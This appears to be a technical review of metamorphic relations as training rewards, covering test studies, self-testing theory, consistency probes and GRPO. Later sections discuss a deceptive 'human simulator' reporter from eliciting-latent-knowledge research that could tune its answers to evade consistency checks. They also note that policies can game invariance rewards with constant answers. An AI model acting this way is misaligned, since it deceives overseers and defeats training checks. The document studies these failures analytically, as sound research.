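They rejected one of their checks when they moved from the cylinder to air flowing quickly past a wing. The check requires the volume flowing into any small region to equal the volume flowing out, as it must for a fluid of constant density. Fast-moving air changes density, so a correct simulation of the wing would fail the check. For the cylinder, they postponed a strict version of the check because even the reference data failed it slightly when measured on the mesh.

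Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, use a similar check when testing neural networks that imitate slow optimization programs. One such network predicts the cheapest way to run the generators of a power grid, and another finds short round trips through a set of cities. Before testing a network on a pair of inputs, they solve both versions of the problem with a conventional solver and keep the pair only if the two solutions satisfy the relation.

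This step removed only 15 of 6,385 pairs on power grids. On round trips it removed far more, including 42.2% of the 100-city pairs for one relation. That relation adds a new city halfway along a road on the shortest trip. In ordinary geometry this cannot change the trip's length, but the solver rounds every distance to a whole number. For example, a road from (0, 0) to (2, 2) has length 2.83, which rounds to 3. A new city at (1, 1) splits it into two halves of length 1.41, and each rounds to 1. The trip becomes one unit shorter, so a program that reports both lengths correctly violates the relation.

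Rounding inside the neural network also causes false alarms. Reordering the input changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result. Nair and colleagues reran 53 combinations of model and relation with small or moderate discrepancies at higher precision. The discrepancy shrank to the level of rounding error in 36 combinations and hardly changed in the other 17. A test that required exact equality would have reported all 53 as violations.

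A problem can also have several correct answers. Two round trips may tie for shortest, and a model that returns one before the transformation and the other after it has made no mistake. Nair and colleagues avoid this false alarm by comparing lengths instead of routes. Let $L^*$ be the shortest possible length, and let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the lengths of the model's two trips, both measured on the original map. Neither trip can be shorter than $L^*$, so the longer one exceeds $L^*$ by at least $|L_1 - L_2|$. Any difference therefore proves an error of at least that size, even when $L^*$ is unknown.

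Some outputs do not reduce to a single cost. For these they prove a weaker result. Suppose any two correct answers differ by at most $D$, and the model's two answers, once mapped to the same form, differ by $\delta$. If the answers lie at distances $e_1$ and $e_2$ from the nearest correct ones, then

$$\delta \leq e_1 + D + e_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \max(e_1, e_2) \geq \frac{\delta - D}{2}.$$

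If a task has only one correct answer, then $D$, the largest difference between two correct answers, is 0, and any real discrepancy between the model's two answers proves an error. A discrepancy no larger than $D$ doesn't prove an error, because two correct answers could differ by that much. Open-ended tasks are difficult in general because their $D$ is large and usually unknown.

Even with these precautions, the learned models violated many relations. GridSFM-Open, a published model of power grids, violated each of 13 relations on at least one of five grids. Merely renumbering the connection points of a small grid changed one of the model's predictions by about 30,000 times the tolerance. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) tested 17 configurations of such models, two trained and 15 with random weights,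 and every one violated at least six relations.

Passing the relations didn't guarantee good predictions either. LUMINA, another published grid model, satisfied four of the relations on all five grids, including the one that renumbers connection points. But Nair and colleagues checked thousands of predictions from the two published models and from versions with random weights, and none balanced supply and demand closely enough to be physically possible.

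The frequency of violations was also a poor guide to their seriousness. POMO, a model that plans round trips, gave trips of different lengths when the researchers rotated or reflected the map. This happened in 12.7% of cases with 20 cities and in 89.5% with 100. But its trips through 100 cities were on average only 0.35% longer than the shortest possible. An all-or-nothing reward based on this relation would reject most of a nearly optimal solver's answers. A trainer could instead make the penalty proportional to the difference in length.

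A trainer who solved both versions of every problem would have the correct answers and no need for relations. Checks that take less computation are often enough. Peng and Nair derived algebraic conditions for each relation and ran the solver only on a sample, to confirm that they had implemented the transformations correctly. In one set of these checks, all 162 pairs of solutions converged, but the two costs differed by about seven times the tolerance for one of the 18 combinations of grid and relation, and Peng and Nair left that combination out. Some of the conditions for round trips can also be checked without a solver. A short script can use the rounded distances to check whether a detour through a new city might count as shorter than the direct road.

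### Language models

Transformations of text have no such conditions to check. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models answered questions about a passage, decided whether one sentence follows from another, rated the sentiment of a text, and identified how two people or things are related. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 test groups, each made up of a source input and its follow-ups.

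The average violation rate was 18%, and rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%. A relation about chains of implication was at the low end. If one sentence implies a second and the second implies a third, the model must not find a contradiction between the first and the third. Models almost never break this requirement because it is so weak. A relation about reversal was at the high end. If the model has named a one-way relation between two entities, such as author and work, swapping them should make it name the opposite relation. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate of the three models, at 14%. All three models are now old, so the causes of the violations are more informative than their number.

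The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real errors. They sampled at most three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so that relations with many violations would not dominate. The 62% therefore describes the typical relation and may differ from the share among all violations. The remaining 38%, which were false alarms, is within the range of 0% to 57% found in earlier studies of language software.

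The transformation was the most common source of false alarms. Hermes 2, one of the models under test, wrote the paraphrases and other complex edits, and simple scripts did the rest. Asked to misspell a word in a question about the capital of Chile, Hermes 2 turned "capital" into "apitpul". A reader who cannot recognize the word has no reason to give the same answer. Other edits changed the input too little to change the answer, though the relation required a different one. Whether an edit preserves the answer also depends on the task. Replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" doesn't change what a question asks for, but calling a film "superb" instead of "great" may justify a higher sentiment score.

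Comparing the outputs caused many of the other false alarms. For free-form answers, Cho and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar the two texts were, and treated them as equivalent if the similarity was above 0.8. This method often missed that two answers both meant "unknown", which explains 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In the relation-naming task, 24% of the false alarms arose because several answers were correct. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer before the edit and the other after it is right both times. The sentence-implication task had no such problem, because the model chooses among three fixed words, which a script can compare exactly.

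Repeating the test removes only some false alarms. Cho and colleagues took about 99,000 violations and ran each test nine more times. False alarms from comparing outputs seldom persisted, because the model soon happened to word both answers alike. But 46% of false alarms from bad transformations recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of real errors. A trainer who counted only persistent violations would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of real errors.

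### What labelled tests missed, and what the relations missed

The datasets in this study had labels, so Cho and colleagues could check whether the answer to each source input was correct. In 11% of all test groups, the source answer matched its label but the relation still failed. They present these as faults that ordinary labelled tests miss. However, the figure is a share of test groups rather than errors, and it includes false alarms. Labels could also have caught some of the real faults, because when an edit should leave the answer unchanged, the source input's label applies to the follow-up input too.

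The relations missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong source answers. In 27% of test groups the source answer was wrong but the relation held, and in only 10% the source answer was wrong and the relation failed. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to misunderstand a paraphrase of it in the same way.

The published figures also show how often the relations failed when the source answer was right and when it was wrong. The percentages below are calculated from rounded shares, so differences of a few points mean little.

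| Task | Violation rate when the source answer was right | Violation rate when the source answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 12% | 13% |
| Deciding whether a sentence follows | 18% | 21% |
| Rating sentiment | 27% | 28% |
| Naming the relation between entities | 31% | 34% |

Within each task, the relations failed almost as often for right answers as for wrong ones. Many of the edits damage the text with typing errors or random characters, so the model may answer the clean source question correctly and go wrong only on the follow-up. The labels in the last task are also unreliable, because the researchers picked each one at random from several correct relations. The table averages over all 36 relations, but some are much better than others, and Cho and colleagues recommend a few with many violations and few false alarms, including the reversal of one-way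 relations. Still, a trainer who picked relations at random from this collection and used them to reward source answers would hardly be rewarding correctness.

### The two error rates in a reward

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to an output that satisfies the relation and 0 to one that doesn't. Let $\alpha$ be the false-alarm rate, here the probability that a correct output gets no reward, and $\beta$ the miss rate, the probability that a wrong output gets one. A correct output then earns $1 - \alpha$ on average and a wrong one earns $\beta$, so the advantage of being right is

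$$1 - \alpha - \beta.$$

A perfect answer key gives an advantage of 1. If the advantage is 0, the reward does not distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, however many the trainer scores.

When the policy writes programs for exact problems, $\alpha$ can be very close to zero. The main danger is invalid relations, which the students' trainers usually spotted in under a minute. A trainer can also run each relation on a program known to be correct, as both Liu and colleagues and Saha and Kanewala did before they made mutants. A sound relation stays sound for every program the policy writes for that task, so only $\beta$ then matters.

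The advantage varies widely even among programs. It is close to 1 for the faults that an oracle would expose in Liu and colleagues' five programs. If there are no false alarms, it is 0.63 for the genetic algorithm with relations on the whole program and 0.15 for the Weka classifier. These figures treat mutants as typical wrong programs, but the low scores on Li and colleagues' conceptual faults suggest that a policy's own mistakes may be harder to catch.

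For physical simulations and network optimization, $\alpha$ depends on the case. Rounded distances or a change in air density can invalidate a relation that holds elsewhere, so the verifier has to check the conditions each time. There is little evidence on $\beta$ in these fields, because the studies of learned optimizers counted violations without inserting a representative set of faults.

For language tasks, the advantage is the difference between the two columns of the table, which is at most about 0.04. That difference comes from comparing answers to different questions, while training often compares several answers to the same question, so the advantage in practice could be higher or lower. A trainer can reduce $\alpha$ by choosing tasks with a fixed set of answers and edits that a script can make exactly. Reducing $\beta$ is harder because it requires edits that change how the model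 handles the question when its first answer was wrong. All of these rates come from models that had not been trained to satisfy the relations, and $\beta$ may rise once training rewards any output that passes.

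## Which wrong answers satisfy every relation

A detection rate depends on which faults a researcher inserts, but training can lead a policy to any output that earns the reward, including mistakes nobody thought to insert. A trainer therefore needs to know which wrong functions satisfy the relations. Each relation is an equation or inequality in an unknown function $f$, and a wrong function that solves all of them will pass every test based on them.

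### Counting the solutions

Suppose a task has three questions, each in two wordings, and three possible answers, A, B and C. There are $3^6 = 729$ functions from the six inputs to the three answers, one of which is correct. An invariance relation requires the same answer to both wordings of a question. This leaves one free choice per question, so $3^3 = 27$ functions satisfy the relation, and 26 of them are wrong.

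The relation has removed 702 of the 728 wrong functions, or 96%. That would look like an excellent score in a mutation test, yet the relation gives no information about the answer to any single question. For every question, A, B and C are each the answer in nine of the 27 remaining functions. A label for the first question leaves nine functions, a label for the second leaves three, and a label for the third leaves only the correct one. Without the relation, the trainer would have needed six labels instead of three.

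Relations between the questions further reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the trainer knows that the second answer comes one letter after the first and the third comes one letter after the second, with A following C. Only three functions remain, so one label determines all six outputs. Relations like these link the inputs into groups in which any one output determines the rest. Each group needs one label, or none if the relations alone determine an output.

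Three of the 27 functions give the same answer to every input. Constant answers satisfy every pure invariance relation on every task because rewording the input never changes them, so adding more paraphrases doesn't rule them out. A policy rewarded only for invariance can earn the full reward by ignoring the question, and some training runs have ended that way.

A change relation requiring different answers to the first and second questions rules out the constant functions, but 18 of the 27 functions still pass. Swapping A and B throughout any of those 18 gives another function that passes, because the relations depend only on whether answers are the same or different. To tell A from B, the trainer needs a label or a relation that treats the two differently.

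Constant answers also satisfy some change relations. A search engine that reports ten results for every query satisfies the rule that adding a keyword must not increase the number of results. A shortest-path program that returns length 0 for every pair of nodes satisfies both relations from the 1998 report, since swapping start and goal leaves 0 unchanged and 0 + 0 = 0. It also satisfies the rule that doubling every edge length doubles the path length. A relation that adds a fixed amount to the path length excludes this program. If the tester attaches a new node to the goal by a single edge of length 1, the path to the new node must be 1 longer than the path to the old goal.

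### Four relations for the sine function

Segura and colleagues tested a sine program with the relation $f(\pi - x) = f(x)$. A tester could add three more:

$$f(-x) = -f(x), \qquad f(x + 2\pi) = f(x), \qquad f(3x) = 3f(x) - 4f(x)^3.$$

The only constant that satisfies all four relations is 0, but $\sin kx$ also satisfies them for every odd number $k$, such as 3 or 5. The last relation, for instance, is an identity that holds for the sine of any angle, so it holds for $5x$ as well as for $x$.

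Labels remove these impostors a few at a time:

| Function | Value at $\pi/2$ | Value at $\pi/6$ | Value at $\pi/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin x$ (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sin 3x$ | −1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\sin 5x$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.71 |
| $\sin 17x$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The label $f(\pi/2) = 1$ rules out the zero function and $\sin 3x$. $\sin 5x$ satisfies that label and $f(\pi/6) = 1/2$, but not $f(\pi/4) = \sqrt{2}/2$. $\sin 17x$ satisfies all three labels.

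A label at a better-chosen input, such as $f(1) = \sin 1 \approx 0.84$, removes every $\sin kx$ except the right one, because no other whole number has exactly the same sine as 1. It still leaves functions that combine several of these solutions. The four relations connect the input 12 with −12, $\pi - 12$, $12 + 2\pi$, 36 and whatever those inputs lead to in turn, but not with most other numbers. A function that equals $\sin x$ on one linked group of inputs and $\sin 5x$ on another therefore satisfies every relation. There are infinitely many groups, so no finite number of labels can rule out every wrong function.

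A fifth relation can do what the labels could not. Sine rises steadily between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, so $f(x) < f(y)$ whenever $-\pi/2 \leq x < y \leq \pi/2$. With this relation added, sine is the only solution, and the tester needs no labels at all:

1. Putting $x = 0$ into $f(-x) = -f(x)$ gives $f(0) = 0$.
2. Let $a = f(\pi/2)$. The relations make $f(3\pi/2)$ equal to $f(-\pi/2)$, which is $-a$. The tripling relation then gives $-a = 3a - 4a^3$, so $a$ is 0, 1 or −1. Since $f$ rises from 0, $a = 1$.
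3. Let $b = f(\pi/6)$. Tripling gives $1 = 3b - 4b^3$, so $b$ is 1/2 or −1, and again only the positive value fits.
4. Dividing by three again and again fixes $f$ at points as close together as anyone likes. Because $f$ rises between them, it has no room to differ from sine anywhere.

The rising relation succeeds because it compares every input in the range with every other, so no group of inputs goes uncompared with the rest. Here the set of relations amounts to an oracle, at least for a tester who could check every input, though Chen and colleagues were right that a set of relations need not be one.

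### Passing most of the checks

No tester can check every input. In 1993 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a theory of self-testing programs, which shows how much a tester can conclude from random checks alone. Their main example is linearity, which means that $f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for all $x$ and $y$. The numbers may wrap around at some limit, as hours do on a clock. The tester picks $x$ and $y$ at random, runs the program $P$ on $x$, $y$ and $x + y$, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the equation.

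Let $r$ be the probability that $P$ fails one such check, and let $d$ be the share of inputs on which $P$ differs from the nearest linear function. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, proves that

$$r \geq \min\left(\frac{d}{2}, \frac{1}{6}\right).$$

If $r$ is below 1/6, some linear function agrees with $P$ on all but a fraction $2r$ of inputs. Suppose a program passes 100 random checks in a row. If $r$ were 5% or more, the chance of passing them all would be at most 0.6%, so the tester can be fairly confident that $P$ agrees with a linear function on at least 90% of inputs. The same 100 checks are enough whether there are a thousand possible inputs or a trillion.

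The proof constructs the linear function by voting. For a given $x$, every $y$ casts a vote for the value $P(x + y) - P(y)$, and $g(x)$ is the value with the most votes. An averaging argument shows that $P$ and $g$ differ on at most a share $2r$ of inputs. A second calculation shows that for every $x$, the winning value gets at least a share $1 - 2r$ of the votes, which is more than two-thirds. Now take any $x$ and $y$. For a random $z$, each of these equations fails with probability below one-third:

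$$g(x) = P(x+z) - P(z), \quad g(y) = P(z) - P(z-y), \quad g(x+y) = P(x+z) - P(z-y).$$

Some $z$ must therefore satisfy all three equations. Adding the first two gives $g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y)$, so $g$ is exactly linear.

Voting can also correct a program's wrong answers. If $P$ gives the correct value on at least four-fifths of inputs, a user can split $x$ at random into $x_1 + x_2$ and compute $P(x_1) + P(x_2)$. As *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains, each attempt is right with probability at least 3/5, so the most common result over many attempts is almost certainly correct.

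Both arguments depend on the follow-up inputs being unrelated to the source input. When $y$ is random, $x + y$ is equally likely to be any input, so a mistake at $x$ is checked against correct outputs elsewhere. A paraphrase, however, keeps the difficulty of the original question, which fits the finding of Cho and colleagues that relations missed nearly three-quarters of wrong source answers. The theorem also assumes that running $P$ on one input does not affect its output on the next. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (Arora, Kelman and Meir, 2024) studies a harder version in which an adversary may alter the function between queries.

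A middling pass rate guarantees much less. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, gives an example by Don Coppersmith that amounts to rounding every number to the nearest multiple of 3, with numbers wrapping around at, say, 999. Rounding 4 and 7 gives 3 and 6, which add up to 9, but their sum, 11, rounds to 12, so the check fails. Checks fail only when both numbers are one above a multiple of 3 or both are one below, which happens in 2/9 of cases. The function passes the other 78% of checks, so a reward equal to the share of checks passed would be 0.78, even though every linear function disagrees with it on at least two-thirds of inputs.

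### Close to the wrong function

A perfect score shows only that the program is close to some linear function. If the task is to multiply by 7, a program that multiplies by 8 passes every check, and so does one that always returns 0. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) treats testing for linearity and testing for multiplication by a particular number $b$ as separate problems.

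The problems differ by a single known value. A computer can work out $b \cdot 2^n$ without multiplying, by writing $b$ in binary and appending $n$ zeros. The tester then checks that $P(x) + P(2^n - x) = b \cdot 2^n$ for random $x$, which a program with the wrong multiplier always fails. Devadas and Rubinfeld's algorithm needs 96 of these checks and about 1,200 linearity checks to catch, with a probability of at least 3/4, a program that is wrong on at least one-eighth of inputs. When the tester doesn't know $b$, their other algorithm takes the value at $2^n$ from the program itself. The remaining steps are nearly the same, but a program that consistently multiplies by the wrong number now passes.

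A change relation can replace the known value. Warmbrand's example is a program for remainders. Suppose it should return the last three digits of $x$, for $x$ from 0 to 999,999. This function is linear if the sums wrap around, but so are the last three digits of $2x$ and the constant 0. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld add a neighbour test, $f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1$. Among the linear functions, only the correct one satisfies it.

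The neighbour test would be nearly useless without the linearity test. A program that is correct on the lower half of the inputs and 1 too high on the upper half gives wrong outputs for half of the inputs. Yet it breaks the neighbour relation at only two of the million inputs, where the halves meet, so random checks will almost never detect the error. The same program fails five-eighths of the linearity checks. Relations can differ greatly in how far a program can be from an exact solution while still passing nearly all the checks, and counting the exact solutions does not reveal this difference.

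Tolerances raise the same problem. Magniez, in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*, describes a function that drifts away from every linear one while nearly satisfying the equation everywhere. One version is

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,x \log_2(|x| + 1).$$

A program that should return its input unchanged could pass every linearity check with a tolerance of 2% of the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$, yet return about 1.2 million when $x$ is a million. The ratio of output to input would keep growing with $x$. A tolerance of fixed size does not allow this unlimited drift. Magniez therefore multiplies small inputs by a power of two before checking them, so that a proportional tolerance is nearly the same as a fixed one.

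Warmbrand lists multiplication of integers, matrices and polynomials among the functions that suit these methods. In each case, a mathematician can prove which functions satisfy the relations. Nobody has such a proof for questions about the world, and research on the internal states of language models shows what else can satisfy the relations besides the truth.

### Consistency as a search for knowledge

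A language model may produce false text even when its internal activations contain information about the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read off that information without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations on each statement and converts it into a probability that the statement is true. Burns and colleagues choose the weights by minimizing

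$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2,$$

averaged over all the pairs, where $x^+$ is the statement with "Yes" and $x^-$ the one with "No".

The first term is a change relation, which requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. This relation also has a constant solution, a probe that returns 0.5 for everything. The second term penalizes that solution by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. Before fitting the probe, Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation for "Yes" statements and for "No" statements, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.

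Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on labels. The loss does not determine which group of statements is true, since swapping true and false throughout leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so the 71.2% depends slightly on labels. They suggest a way to choose the reading without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is false, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement is therefore the false one.

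Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has it. Let $h(q)$ be 1 or 0 according to any rule, such as whether question $q$ contains an even number of letters. Set $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. The probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so the loss is zero. Ten questions allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such assignments, all with zero loss, and only one is correct. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. If the loss treats "Yes" and "No" alike, swapping the two probabilities on any subset of questions changes those answers without changing the loss.

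Adding more logical checks would not guarantee correct answers. If you assign true or false at random to ten logically independent statements, the rules for "not", "and" and "or" determine the truth of every compound statement built from them, and the result passes any check based on those rules. All of these assignments are logically possible, so consistency checks cannot identify the one that matches the facts.

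Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfect but wrong probe exists for every feature, but they note that a weighted sum of activations may be unable to express it and that training may not find it. So they tested which probes training does find. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, asked whether each review was positive or negative, and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Probes had predicted the sentiment well on the original text. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes from contrast-consistent search identified the added word every time.

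Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this test was artificial, since real datasets rarely contain anything so blatant. In a more natural version, the text included the opinion of a character named Alice, again positive or negative at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

Burns and colleagues' probes often worked on tasks quite different from those they were fitted to, which a quirk of one dataset would not explain. But the consistency relation may have contributed little to this success. A simpler method, which ignores the relation and looks for the direction in which the activations within each pair differ most, was right 70.1% of the time in their tests, about one point less than the probes. The probes seem to find the most prominent difference left between the two statements, whether or not it is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised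 Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise notes that the probing method subtracts the averages to remove the most salient difference, then assumes the next most salient one is knowledge.

A policy rewarded for consistent answers has more freedom than a probe, because training can change the whole model. The policy also starts with a great deal of knowledge, so the correct solution may be the nearest one, but the relation does not keep the policy there.

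### Reporting what a person would believe

A few labels would expose random words and letter counts as wrong solutions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a wrong solution that agrees with every label a person can supply. In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show, and its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

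Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when someone fakes the camera's view so well that no person would notice, and in those cases nobody can provide a correct label. Simple consistency checks don't separate them either, because a person who believes that the diamond is safe also denies that it is missing.

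Christiano and colleagues therefore consider comparing the reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the system stops him, and some harmless-looking action helps corrupt the camera. When the system takes this action, the predictor gives a 49% chance that the camera hides a theft and a 1% chance that the system stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe in about 50% of cases. A person who doesn't understand the action finds the two explanations equally likely, so the human simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%.

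If the human simulator's reports of tampering and of a safe diamond were independent, both would appear in about 6% of these cases. They appear together in only 0.5%, because one explanation makes the other unnecessary. The direct translator also reports both in 0.5% of cases, but that is the rate expected under independence, given its individual rates of 49% and 1%. A penalty for reporting both less often than expected under independence would therefore favour the direct translator, and it requires no label for any individual scene.

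A dishonest reporter could learn to avoid the penalty by starting from a person's likely beliefs, looking for combinations that would seem suspicious, and adjusting its answers to hide them. To choose the adjustments, it must find where the person's understanding is mistaken. Running the full predictor for this might take more computation than honest translation, but a model only twice as complex as the person's might reveal enough of the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor is a trillion times as complex as the person's model, cheating could take less computation than translating honestly.

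Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would determine the truth on their own. The five relations for sine do determine the function, but they rest on complete knowledge of how sine behaves, and no one has comparable relations for events in a vault. The researchers call their argument "very far from watertight". Some check might make honesty much easier than cheating, even if both could pass.

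Whether training would then find the honest reporter depends on which solutions it favours. A preference for simple solutions does not reliably select the correct one. For the four original sine relations, the simplest solution is the function that always returns 0. A direct translator may also be more complicated than a human simulator, because it becomes more complex as the predictor does, while a human simulator needs only a model of the person and access to the predicted video.

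Other proposals examine the reporter's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a group of entries that try to detect a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. For example, a second model could try to predict a person's responses from the reporter's activations, and success would count against the reporter. Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about asking why a reporter is consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is, whereas a human simulator has to search for a consistent story. The researchers did not yet know how to turn this difference into a test.

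Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods will still have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of someone it simulates. In a small example from one of their experiments, the text described Alice's views in general terms but did not state her opinion of the item in question, so a probe could match her answers only if the model had worked them out. On the items where her views led to a different answer, almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search learned Alice's opinion. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

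## How a relation becomes a reward

To use a relation in training, the verifier has to turn each comparison of outputs into a number, and the training algorithm receives only that number. What the policy learns depends on which output gets the number and on how the trainer combines several relations.

### From a comparison to a number

Take a policy that has to write a program for finding shortest paths. One round of training goes as follows:

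1. The policy writes a program.
2. The verifier draws a source input, swaps start and goal to make the follow-up input, and runs the program on both.
3. It compares the outputs, with a tolerance for rounding errors.
4. It converts the result to a number, for instance 1 if the lengths match and 0 if they don't.
5. The training algorithm makes programs with a high number more probable, and the next round starts from the changed policy.

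The verifier can repeat steps 2 and 3 with other inputs and other relations before it calculates the reward.

Let $y$ be the program and $y(u)$ its output on source input $u$. Relation $i$ has a transformation $T_i$ and a rule $g_i$ that turns the source output into the output expected on the follow-up input. When the transformation swaps start and goal, $g_i$ leaves the length as it is, and when it doubles every edge, $g_i$ doubles the length. With a distance $d$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$, the result of one check is

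$$s_i(y, u) = \mathbf{1}\big[\, d\big(y(T_i(u)),\; g_i(y(u))\big) \leq \varepsilon_i \,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For $m$ relations and $n$ source inputs, a simple reward for a check on the artefact is the share of checks passed:

$$R_{\text{artefact}}(y) = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} s_i(y, u_j).$$

In a check on the answers, the policy itself takes the place of the program. It gives the answer $a$ to a source question $q$ and, in separate prompts, an answer $b_i$ to each follow-up question $T_i(q)$. The reward for $a$ is then

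$$R_{\text{answers}}(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\, d(b_i,\, g_i(a)) \leq \varepsilon_i \,\big], \qquad b_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T_i(q)),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\sim$ means that $b_i$ is a random sample from it.

The two formulas look alike, but a violation identifies the source of the error only in the first. There, a single program produced both outputs, so if they violate a valid relation, that program is wrong and should get a lower reward. In the second formula, the policy gave two separate answers, and a disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

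Suppose a policy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time in its source wording and 60% of the time in its follow-up wording. If the errors are independent, the answers disagree 42% of the time, and the source answer is correct in 86% of those cases. Penalizing both answers after every disagreement therefore punishes many correct source answers. Correct answers still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones in both wordings, but the gap is much smaller for source answers (0.6 versus 0.4) than for follow-up answers (0.9 versus 0.1). If the policy were right only 40% of the time in the follow-up wording, a correct source answer would receive 0.4 on average and a wrong one 0.6. Training would then push the policy towards wrong answers in the wording it handles well.

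The trainer can prevent this by holding the source answer fixed and training only on the follow-up. The follow-up answer then moves towards the source answer, whether or not the source answer is right. Training this way therefore helps only if the policy answers the source wording more reliably than the follow-up wording. Without labels, the trainer has to guess that it does.

Extra runs also take far more compute when the policy has to generate the answers. In *Option-GRPO*, Kadam (2026) trained a model to use unfamiliar software libraries. Running one of its programs in a sandbox took 1.8 seconds on average, whereas a follow-up question requires a whole new generation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much text a reward that needs extra generations can use. They graded the steps of mathematical solutions by sampling four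 continuations from each of five points in a solution and counting how many reached the right answer. The continuations made up 91% of all generated text. For the same amount of text, a small model trained this way received 50 updates, compared with 584 for one rewarded only for final answers, and its accuracy ended 14.3 percentage points lower. At equal training time, the gap was still 7.8 points.

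Follow-up questions can take somewhat less compute. Most don't depend on the source answer, so the trainer can reuse one set of follow-up answers for every answer the policy gives to the source question. The trainer can also train on the follow-up answers, whereas Singh and colleagues discarded their continuations in this comparison.

### Comparing the samples in a group

A reward of 0.6 is good if other attempts at the same task earn 0.2, and poor if they earn 1. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this comparison directly. For each prompt, the policy produces a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Each response gets an advantage,

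$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one of four responses earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each.

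*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) gives the full quantity that GRPO maximizes:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-c, 1+c)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved by more than $c$ in the favoured direction. The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, usually the model before training. Trainers often leave this term out by setting $\beta$ to 0.

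If all responses in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is 0, so every advantage is 0, as *BV-Blend* (2026) proves. The policy then learns nothing from the group, even though the trainer has generated and checked $G$ responses. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) therefore tracks the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group.

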